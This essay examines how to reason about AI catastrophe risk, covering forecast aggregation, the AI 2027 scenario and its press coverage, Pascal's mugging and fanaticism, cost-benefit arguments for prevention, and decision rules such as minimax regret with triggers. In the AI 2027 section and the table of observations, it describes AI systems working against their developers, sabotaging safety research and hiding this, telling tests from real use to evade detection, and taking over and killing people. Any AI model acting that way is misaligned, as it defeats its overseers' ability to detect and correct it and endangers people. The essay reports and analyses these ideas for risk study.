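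The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. It draws a value for each step from the range of answers instead of using a single number, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Most of the results are low because one small value is enough to make the product small. About a third of the simulated risks were below 1%, and about 8% were above 35%.

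A simpler example shows why the headline number is disputed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chances and independently of the others. There are four possible levels of risk:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
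| Three | 1/8 | 72.9% |

The risk is below 9% in seven cases out of eight. The ordinary average, weighted by the likelihood of each case, is 12.5%. The essay instead uses the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. This gives very small values more influence, and the result is about 3%.

The ordinary average is the one to use for a bet whenever there is a spread of possible risks, so in this example a ticket that pays £100 if the catastrophe happens is worth £12.50, not £3. The essay's simulated results have an ordinary average of 9.65%, which is about six times its headline figure and not far below the Future Fund's estimate.

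The case for the geometric mean is stronger when combining the opinions of forecasters who disagree. The essay's data come from a survey, so some geometric averaging could be reasonable for combining the responses. But any uncertainty about the level of risk that remains after that should go into an ordinary average.

The essay argues that the whole distribution matters more than any average of it, and this part of its argument holds up. In the three-step example, almost three-quarters of the total risk comes from the one case in eight where every step is likely. Research that showed whether we are in that case would be extremely valuable. The essay recommends spending more on such research, for example on how likely AI systems are to be easy to control, and less on estimating when AI will arrive. It also treats 1.6% as a serious risk, noting that a 1.6% chance of death would be reason to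 think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger.

### What happened to *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows how easily readers can mistake a scenario for a forecast. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. Over that year, the company's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating people at every task. Its researchers then find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. After someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of managers and officials must decide whether to slow down.

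AI 2027 has two endings. If the committee continues the race, AI systems gradually take over government and industry, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, the company switches to a safer design and humans survive, although a small group may end up with most of the power. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, told the AXRP podcast that they included a second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

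The title had the opposite effect. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the year its authors considered most likely for AGI, but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, also published medians for an easier milestone, the superhuman coder, assuming that no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown got in the way:

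| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three professional forecasters at FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Readers who saw only the title could easily miss how wide these intervals were. In late 2025 and early 2026, the group moved its medians later, and newspapers reported this as a retreat from a firm prediction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

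The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, and complained that journalists had compared its old most likely year with its new median. Some had also attributed a result based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo. Compared median to median, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The group wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied making a mistake. Later in 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier.

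The complaint is justified, but the group is partly to blame. It put a year in the title and described its goal as "predictive accuracy". It also admits that it didn't report its old medians very prominently. By the time Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, changing the dates in the story would have taken a lot of work. The group added a note about its medians to the scenario in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

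The details are much less likely than the general direction. Lifland put the chance that AI would develop the particular goals described in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thinks an AI that had taken control would more likely than not leave some people alive, since doing so would take few resources. A reader could therefore reject the story's biological weapon, and even the extinction, and still agree with its authors about the danger of losing control.

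However, the story would be unrealistically uneventful if every step were the most likely one. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any particular month, the best guess is that nothing extraordinary happens, but over five years there is an 84% chance of at least one extraordinary event.

It is useful to ask which parts of a scenario would still matter if its details and dates were wrong. The committee's problem in *AI 2027* is one such part. A company might find ambiguous evidence that its AI is untrustworthy while a competitor is close behind. This could happen in 2027 or 2040, with or without a Chinese theft. Comparing several scenarios also helps keep one vivid story from crowding out the alternatives. The group offered prizes for alternatives to its own scenario, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones people wrote.

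### Choosing scenarios to prepare for

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts mainly to structure scenarios. They want governments to plan for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly those they are poorly prepared for. They compare these to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which need comprehensive plans even if officials think they are unlikely.

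The theft of an AI model is a good candidate. It is plausible because intelligence agencies already steal valuable technology, and it could be very consequential if the model were good at cyberattacks or AI research. Officials can measure a company's preparedness by testing its security, even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Better security would also help against ordinary criminals, so the money wouldn't be wasted if *AI 2027* turned out to be completely wrong. Sarma and colleagues expect that preparations for difficult scenarios will often be useful in easier ones.

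Planners still need probabilities under this approach. Someone has to decide what is plausible, and a story with plenty of causal detail will seem more plausible than it should. The criteria also don't indicate how much to spend. A government could list hundreds of dangerous scenarios it is poorly prepared for, and it would need at least rough probabilities to choose among them. The main advantage of the approach is that planners can start with questions they can answer, such as who would be in charge during an emergency and whether anyone has practised the response.

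### Rewriting an alarming sentence

Someone might remember the race ending roughly as "AI will wipe out humanity by 2030". That sentence includes no conditions or probability, and nobody could learn much from it before 2030. Adding a single probability would help only a little. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton says that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

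A better approach is the one Redwood Research took with Anthropic's prediction, which was to define the event precisely, give it a probability and describe what progress would have to look like along the way. The same can be done here in three steps, with deadlines that allow for slower progress. The ranges are rough judgements for illustration:

- **Capability.** By the end of 2035, AI outperforms leading experts at nearly all cognitive work: 20–70%.
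- **Deployment.** If so, companies or governments put it in charge of important systems before independent testers can tell whether it reliably follows instructions: 30–70%.
- **Loss of control.** If both happen, people are unable to correct the AI or switch it off for at least a year, starting before 2045: 2–30%.

Multiplying the low ends gives about 0.1%, and multiplying the high ends gives about 15%. The rewritten claim is:

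> If AI outperforms leading experts at nearly all cognitive work by the end of 2035, and is running important systems before anyone can reliably test it, there is a 2–30% chance that people will lose control of it before 2045 and not regain it for at least a year. The chance that all of this happens is about 0.1–15%.

The claim is now about losing control, because extinction would require a further step and nobody could check afterwards whether it had happened. The claim covers only one route to disaster, but people who disagree can now identify which number they would change. For example, anyone who is 99.99% certain of this route must be at least that certain of every step in it.

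Some observations would change the estimate long before 2045:

| Observation | Step it affects | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems complete month-long research projects without help | Capability | Raises it |
| The length of task AI can complete stops growing for two years | Capability | Lowers it |
| A leading company lets its newest AI run the security system that monitors it | Deployment | Raises it |
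| Companies repeatedly delay profitable systems that fail independent tests | Deployment | Lowers it |
| An AI sabotages safety research, and further training only teaches it to hide this | Loss of control | Raises it |
| Testers find nearly all the harmful goals that other researchers have secretly trained into AI systems | Loss of control | Lowers it |

If seeing something would raise an estimate, failing to see it must lower the estimate, at least slightly. Suppose someone puts the chance of losing control at 10%, given the first two steps. They think there is a 25% chance that researchers will catch an AI sabotaging safety work in the next three years, and that this would raise their estimate to 22%. If three years pass without such a discovery, their estimate should fall to 6%, because

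$$0.25 \times 22\% + 0.75 \times 6\% = 10\%.$$

Suppose someone would become more worried about AI if researchers caught one sabotaging their work, and just as worried if they didn't, because the AI must be hiding it. Since either result would raise that person's estimate of the risk, the estimate should already be higher today.

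## Should a tiny probability of an enormous loss decide what we do?

Someone who accepts that AI carries some risk of catastrophe still has to decide how much to give up to reduce that risk. One way to decide is by expected value, which multiplies the size of the loss by its probability. If the loss is large enough, the expected loss is large even when the probability is tiny, and following the rule would then mean doing things that hardly anyone would do.

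### Pascal's wager and the mugger

Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century mathematician, argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. Believers give up some pleasures, but if God exists they gain infinite happiness. Suppose the pleasures are worth 1,000 units and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that God exists. The expected value of believing is $10^{-9} \times \infty - 1{,}000 = \infty$, and it would still be infinite if the chance were one in a trillion. A common reply is that there is also some tiny chance of a god who rewards only unbelievers. Disbelief then has infinite expected value too, so we can't use expected value to choose between them.

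*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a similar problem without infinities. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the money at one happy day of life, and puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion ($10^{-16}$). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion ($10^{18}$) extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had put the chance a million times lower, the mugger could have promised a million times as many days.

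Baumann (2009) objects that the mugger names his reward only after Pascal has committed to a probability. Pascal could instead say that larger promises are less believable. If he thinks the chance of receiving $n$ days is never more than 1 in $100n$, the expected gain never exceeds a hundredth of a day. This stops the mugger only if the probability keeps falling at least as fast as the promise grows, and it isn't obvious why the evidence would always support that.

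In the discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one commenter accepts the wager for moral choices but thinks people can avoid Pascal's mugging, because it depends on someone adjusting an offer to exploit them. The commenter admits to having no concrete proposal for doing so. Such a defence wouldn't help with natural dangers such as asteroids, where nobody is making an offer.

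### Fifty thousand good trades

Paying the mugger is an example of fanaticism. In decision theory, this is the view that any nonzero probability of a good outcome is better than any certain good, provided the outcome is good enough. For losses, it means accepting any certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough one.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks, because every alternative has serious drawbacks. The paper imagines a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with 99.9% probability, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

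| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | $10^{693}$ | 50% |
| 4,603 | $10^{4{,}603}$ | 1% |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | Less than 1 in $10^{21}$ |

Someone who accepts every trade will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting every trade recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. They call the alternative timidity. A timid person may at some point refuse a trade, however much it offers, just to avoid a slight fall in probability. It is hard to say which of the 50,000 trades that person should refuse.

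A person could also say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is worse than the first. These preferences are intransitive, so the devil could charge a small fee for every trade and another for returning the original ticket. The person would end up with the same ticket and less money.

The same paradox applies to losses, with years of suffering instead of happiness. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend in this case. A person might plausibly care less about their millionth happy year than their first, but it's much less plausible that their millionth year of agony hardly matters.

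### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism is the least bad option for moral choices. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who could either buy bednets that are certain to save one life or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future, so expected value favours it even if that chance is 1 in $10^{100}$.

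Wilkinson thinks people should distrust their intuition that this is absurd. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies are good evidence that people neglect 1% risks when they shouldn't, but much weaker evidence that a chance of 1 in $10^{100}$ deserves attention.

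His better arguments concern consistency. If one gamble is better than another, it would be odd if doubling the number of lives at stake in every outcome of both changed their ranking. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept such changes or be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. Being that sensitive means that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, an imperceptible benefit at the slightly higher one is at least as good as saving any number of lives at the slightly lower one.

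*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool (2024)* responds that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. This reasonably defends someone who keeps their wallet, but it is less useful to a government, which needs to know how large a loss must be before the tool fails.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this partly because people live only once. A gamble may produce a gain on average over endless repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat it a quadrillion times. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so long shots will eventually succeed for the world as a whole. But if all eight billion people took a gamble at the mugger's odds, the chance of at least one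 success would be less than one in a million. Wilkinson's reply works only if there are far more decision-makers, and he suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many.

Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, argues that nobody can state probabilities with unlimited precision. He concludes that a rule that lets people ignore events with zero probability must tolerate small errors, and so also let them ignore events with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson objects that the new threshold would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore anything below some probability $\epsilon$, they may also ignore anything below $2\epsilon$, then $3\epsilon$, and eventually everything.

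A threshold also makes the answer depend on how someone describes a risk. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance of exploding this year, and its owner ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000. An engineer lists 10,000 separate ways the plant could explode, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The owner could then ignore all of them, although together they still add up to 1%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities greatly damages people's ability to choose rationally.

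Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It sorts outcomes from worst to best and uses those at either end only to break ties. An outcome is at the bad end if the total chance of that outcome or anything worse is below the threshold. If the explosions are equally bad, their chances are added together, and the total of 1% is too high for the owner to ignore.

But the cut-off is still sharp. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the simplest version gives full weight to a worst case with a probability of 1.01 in 10,000 and almost none to one at 0.99 in 10,000, even if the second would kill a million times as many people. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either gives fanatical advice in some cases or makes preferences circular. Letting the threshold vary with context doesn't solve this.

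Another suggestion, in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is to apply the threshold to whole policies. The chance of dying in a crash on any one drive is tiny, but over a lifetime it is about 1 in 100, so a policy of wearing a seatbelt easily passes. This is sensible for seatbelts, but for rarer dangers the result depends on how many people and years the policy covers, and almost any risk will pass if the policy covers enough of them.

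### Limiting how much extra lives count

Expected value also stops being fanatical if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. For example, suppose the utility of $n$ billion good lives is

$$u(n) = \frac{n}{n + 10}.$$

If ten billion lives have a utility of 0.5 and no number of lives has a utility as high as 1, then a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of any number of lives is worth less than a millionth of one life for certain. The mugger therefore can't promise enough lives to make up for the tiny probability.

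However, the best choice now depends on people whom nobody can affect. Suppose someone can create one billion good lives for certain, or take a 15% chance of creating ten billion. If nobody else has ever lived, the certain option has the higher expected utility, 0.091 compared with 0.075. If 100 billion people have already lived good lives, the gamble is better because it adds about 0.0011, while the certain option adds about 0.0008. Someone deciding what to do today might therefore need to find out how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson considers this absurd, and in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* he defends an argument of this kind against recent criticism.

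A limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to accept. If the same formula measured the badness of torture, increasing the number of victims from one trillion to two trillion would make the outcome only about 0.5% worse.

### Distrusting weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took a different approach in 2011. He argued that people shouldn't take an estimate of expected value literally if it has little support. They should combine it with what they already know about similar projects. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

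$$\mu + (x - \mu) \times \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $x$ is the new estimate and $\sigma$ its typical error, while $\mu$ is the average for similar projects and $\sigma_0$ is their standard deviation. Suppose charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A well-studied charity with an estimate of 10 and an error of 1 has an adjusted value of 5.5. A speculative one with an estimate of 1,000 and an error of 1,000 has an adjusted value of only 1.001.

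In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. The two discuss how far this would protect him from future muggings.

Karnofsky's adjustment is good advice for donors comparing ordinary charities. It is less reliable for catastrophes, because a bell curve gives extreme cases almost no probability. If a few projects are thousands of times better than average, the prior should have a much longer tail, and the adjustment could be far smaller. The adjustment also can't resolve the devil's trades, because everyone offered those trades knows the exact odds.

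### Risk aversion and infinite averages

Caution makes people willing to give up more to prevent an unlikely disaster, even though it might seem to be a reason to avoid long shots. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. With two possible outcomes, it takes the value of the worse one and adds the improvement offered by the better one, multiplied by a function $r(p)$ of the chance $p$ of getting it. A cautious person might use $r(p) = p^2$. If there is a 1% chance of catastrophe, avoiding it gets a weight of $0.99^2 = 98.01\%$, which leaves 1.99% for the catastrophe, about twice its probability.

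With this function, a small risk counts for almost twice its probability, so reducing it is worth almost twice as much. A small chance of a gain, however, counts for less than its probability. The mugger's chance of $10^{-16}$ gets a weight of $10^{-32}$, so he has to promise much more. But as Beckstead and Thomas point out, he can always promise enough unless utility has a limit, so Buchak's theory by itself doesn't prevent fanaticism.

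The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate economics, which he called the dismal theorem. In 2009 he showed that if disasters become rarer too slowly as they get worse, the expected benefit of saving a little more for the future can be infinite. Suppose the chance that future consumption falls below a fraction $c$ of today's is $c/100$. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who is ten times poorer. If consumption can't fall below a fraction $m$ of today's level, the disasters add

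$$\int_m^1 \frac{1}{c^2} \times 0.01 \, dc = 0.01\left(\frac{1}{m} - 1\right)$$

to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future, measured in dollars today. This is 0.99 if the lowest possible consumption is 1% of today's and 9.99 if it is 0.1%. If there is no minimum, it is infinite, and people should apparently give up almost everything now to protect the future.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the probability of disaster falls slowly enough as the losses grow, and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He also found it implausible that a society would pay an unlimited amount to remove a minuscule chance of ruin. Nordhaus was right that the infinite result isn't usable as policy. But in the example, lowering the minimum from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption makes the answer ten times larger,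 and we have no data from such disasters to show which minimum is right.

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined rather than infinite, because the evidence plausibly supports such extreme possibilities, both good and bad. If so, expected value alone can't rank any real option above any other.

### Is AI catastrophe a case of this kind?

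Most published estimates of AI risk are far higher than the probability Pascal gave the mugger. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, which is 38 trillion times as high. With about 8.2 billion people alive today, 0.38% implies about 31 million expected deaths. This figure is rough because if extinction came in 2090, most of today's population would already have died of other causes and other people would have been born. Still, caring about a risk that size doesn't require an unusual theory of value.

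Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that the package would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

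US agencies value safety measures by how much people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average, which is worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per life. If all the benefits arrive after ten years and are discounted at 7% a year, they are worth $646 billion today, well over the package's cost. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

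### What if the estimate has no basis?

The calculation depends heavily on how much we assume the risk would fall. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that with billions of lives at stake, even an estimated 1% chance of catastrophe could seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Relying on an unfounded estimate could therefore lead to enormous mistakes.

Shulman and Thornley give little support for their 0.1-percentage-point figure. They ask readers to imagine many possible worlds that fit the current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to understand but doesn't add evidence for it.

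The break-even point shows how wrong they could be. In their cautious calculation, a $400 billion package breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 percentage points. They put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, so the package would need to remove about 3% of it. If the total risk were only 0.1%, the package would need to remove 62% of it, which seems very unlikely.

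However, the case for much of the package doesn't depend on unprecedented disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that.

The AI measures have less evidence behind them but are much cheaper, at up to $10 billion for research on safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, they would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, that reduction is about 3% of each decade's risk. Nobody can show that safety research will achieve this, but it doesn't seem far-fetched. Stopping AI development would cost far more than $10 billion, so it would need a correspondingly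 stronger case.

### How much can one action change?

The 0.38% figure is the chance of extinction, not the chance that a particular person or policy will prevent it, which may be extremely small for an individual. Suppose a $2,000 donation to AI safety reduces the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. Counting only people alive today, the donation would save 0.008 lives on average, while in Wilkinson's example the same money spent on bednets saves one.

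EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting, which most people don't regard as a mugging. One vote rarely decides an election, but it can be worthwhile because the result affects millions of people. The comparison shows that a small chance of making a difference isn't a problem in itself, but it doesn't show that AI safety is a good use of money. If a million people each made the $2,000 donation and the effects added up, they would reduce the risk by one in a million. That probability is no longer negligible, but each donation would still save only 0.008 lives on average.

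The result changes greatly if future people count. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* updates Bostrom's dialogue by assuming that Earth stays habitable for about a billion years, with an average of a billion people alive at a time. If each lives for 100 years, that makes ten quadrillion future people. The one-in-a-trillion donation now saves 10,000 lives on average. For this donor, AI safety does resemble the mugging, because the case for it comes almost entirely from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number.

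Governments could run into the same problem. Shulman and Thornley warn that a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations could require cuts to Social Security and medical care to fund projects such as self-sustaining underground colonies. They think voters would reject such a policy, and they recommend cost-benefit analysis instead.

### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

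The ten quadrillion figure assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will probably survive for a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model supposes that every century of human existence has the same value $v$ and the same risk of extinction $r$. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

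The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by $fr$. Surviving it is worth $v/r$, which includes this century and everything that may follow. The gain is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

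Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth no more than the value of one century, $v$, because humanity would face the same danger again in the next. A higher risk per century, $r$, may make it easier to reduce the risk by a given number of percentage points, but it also makes each point less valuable. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $0.5v$ if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only $0.005v$ if it is 20%.

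The future is worth more if later centuries are better than this one, for example because more people are alive. But high risk then matters even more, because it makes humanity less likely to reach the best centuries. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century | Every century has equal value | Value grows steadily | Value grows with the square of time |
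|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.1v$ | $0.5v$ | $4.5v$ |
| 2% | $0.1v$ | $5v$ | $495v$ |
| 0.2% | $0.1v$ | $50v$ | $49{,}950v$ |

People who think both that the present risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable usually need to assume what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that humanity faces unusual danger now but will be much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 20 centuries, 200 times as much as in the simple model.

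Thorstad doesn't think the evidence for this hypothesis is good. Whether a trustworthy superintelligent AI would protect humanity from later dangers is also uncertain. According to the *Summary* of another of his papers, he thinks leading models leave out important parameters and inflate the value of reducing extinction risk by many orders of magnitude.

His objection greatly changes the donor's calculation. At a constant risk of 20% per century, and with the same population of a billion, the $2,000 donation saves less than a hundredth of a life instead of 10,000 lives. At 0.1%, it saves about one life, which is roughly as good as the bednets. The objection affects Shulman and Thornley's calculation much less, because about 80% of the American life-years they expect to save belong to people who are already alive.

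## How can one choose a policy without agreeing on the probability?

Cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, but published estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Governments can't avoid choosing a policy by waiting for forecasters to agree, because waiting is also a policy. But people with very different estimates can often support the same policy, and some decision rules don't use a probability.

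### Three rules for one decision

Suppose a government worries that AI will become dangerous within ten years. It can prepare fully now, wait, or prepare in stages. Under the staged plan, it builds the capacity to test AI systems now and delays the expensive measures until a trigger occurs. A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that starts a prepared response. The table gives invented costs, which include the government's spending and any damage from AI.

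| Option | Dangerous AI arrives early | Dangerous AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully | 40 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare in stages | 47 | 3 |

A government that guards against the worst case compares only the largest cost of each option and picks the option where it is smallest. These costs are 40, 100 and 47, so it prepares fully. Under this rule, known as maximin, the other costs in the table don't matter, so the government would still prepare fully if preparing needlessly cost 39 instead of 10.

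Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. If dangerous AI arrives early, full preparation has the lowest loss, at 40, while waiting is 60 worse and the staged plan is 7 worse. If it arrives late, waiting has the lowest loss, at 0, while full preparation is 10 worse and the staged plan is 3 worse. The largest shortfall is therefore 60 for waiting, 10 for full preparation and 7 for the staged plan, which makes the staged plan the minimax regret choice.

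Minimax regret has the odd weakness that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes an immediate moratorium on AI, which would cost 30 if dangerous AI arrives early and 60 if it arrives late. Its largest shortfall is 60, so the rule rejects it. But the moratorium lowers the best possible cost of an early arrival to 30, which raises the staged plan's largest shortfall to 17 and leaves full preparation's at 10. The rule now picks full preparation instead of the staged plan.

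The third rule uses a probability. If $p$ is the chance of an early arrival, the expected costs are

$$\text{full: } 10 + 30p \qquad \text{wait: } 100p \qquad \text{stages: } 3 + 44p.$$

Waiting is cheapest when $p$ is below about 5%, the staged plan is cheapest from there to 50%, and full preparation is cheapest above 50%.

Disagreement about the probability therefore affects the choice only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Two officials who put the chance of an early arrival at 10% and 45% should both choose stages. Two who put it at 4% and 7% should choose differently from each other, although their estimates are much closer.

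Even then, the disagreement may matter little. At 4%, waiting costs 4 on average and the staged plan costs 4.8. At 7%, waiting costs 7 and the staged plan costs 6.1. Whichever official is wrong, the wrong choice adds less than one unit to the expected cost. Only large errors in the probability add much more. If the government waits because it believes the chance is 1%, when 30% would have been a better estimate, its expected cost is 30 instead of the staged plan's 16.2.

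When nobody knows the probability, one can treat every possibility as equally likely, but the result can depend on how the possibilities are divided. With the two possibilities in this table, full preparation and the staged plan tie at 25 each. If "late" is divided into "in 10 to 30 years" and "after that", and each of the three possibilities gets a third, the staged plan wins. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), calls assigning equal probabilities in this way essentially arbitrary.

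### What if the trigger fails?

The staged plan does well partly because the table assumes that the trigger works. If the government misses the trigger, or sees it and does nothing, an early arrival costs 103, which is the 3 already spent plus the 100 it would have lost by waiting.

If the trigger works with probability $w$, the average cost of an early arrival under the staged plan is

$$47w + 103(1 - w) = 103 - 56w.$$

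The staged plan's shortfall from the best choice is then $63 - 56w$. Under minimax regret, the staged plan is better only if this is below 10, the largest shortfall of full preparation, so $w$ must be above about 95%. A stricter version of the rule treats a failed trigger as a separate possibility, without assigning it a probability. The staged plan's largest shortfall is then 63, so full preparation is the better choice under this version, however reliable the trigger seems.

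Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that people will respond in time. He describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that the main purpose of a fire alarm is to make it socially acceptable to leave, and that nothing will do the same for AGI. He expects experts to still disagree shortly before it arrives, and says even the people building a technology can think it is decades away. Wilbur Wright said that in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, he had told his brother people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

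This is a good argument against waiting for a consensus that AGI is near. It is weaker against waiting for a specific trigger, such as a test result showing that an AI system can break into well-defended networks, because officials can agree on the response in advance. However, the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

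The same report describes an "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. Governments that act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

The table suggests how much evidence to wait for. Suppose an ambiguous warning appears, and this is the government's last chance to start the second stage. If it starts, the total cost is 47 if the danger is real and 10 if it is a false alarm. If it doesn't, the cost is 103 or 3. Starting is cheaper when

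$$47p + 10(1-p) < 103p + 3(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these costs, a government that insisted on being even 50% sure would wait much too long. The bar is lower than the 50% needed for full preparation at the beginning, because the government then still had the option of preparing later.

### When is precaution reasonable?

Some people think that uncertainty about a catastrophe is a reason to take strong precautions. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) notes that cost-benefit analysis can go badly wrong if it leaves out a catastrophe because nobody can quantify its probability. One of its examples is runaway AI.

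The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a careful version of the precautionary argument in 2006, using conditions that John Rawls had set out for maximin. Gardiner asks readers to imagine two options. The first leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the second leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the probabilities. Most people would take the second option, and Gardiner thinks guarding against the worst case is reasonable in situations like this one, where three conditions hold:

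- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain by taking the risk.
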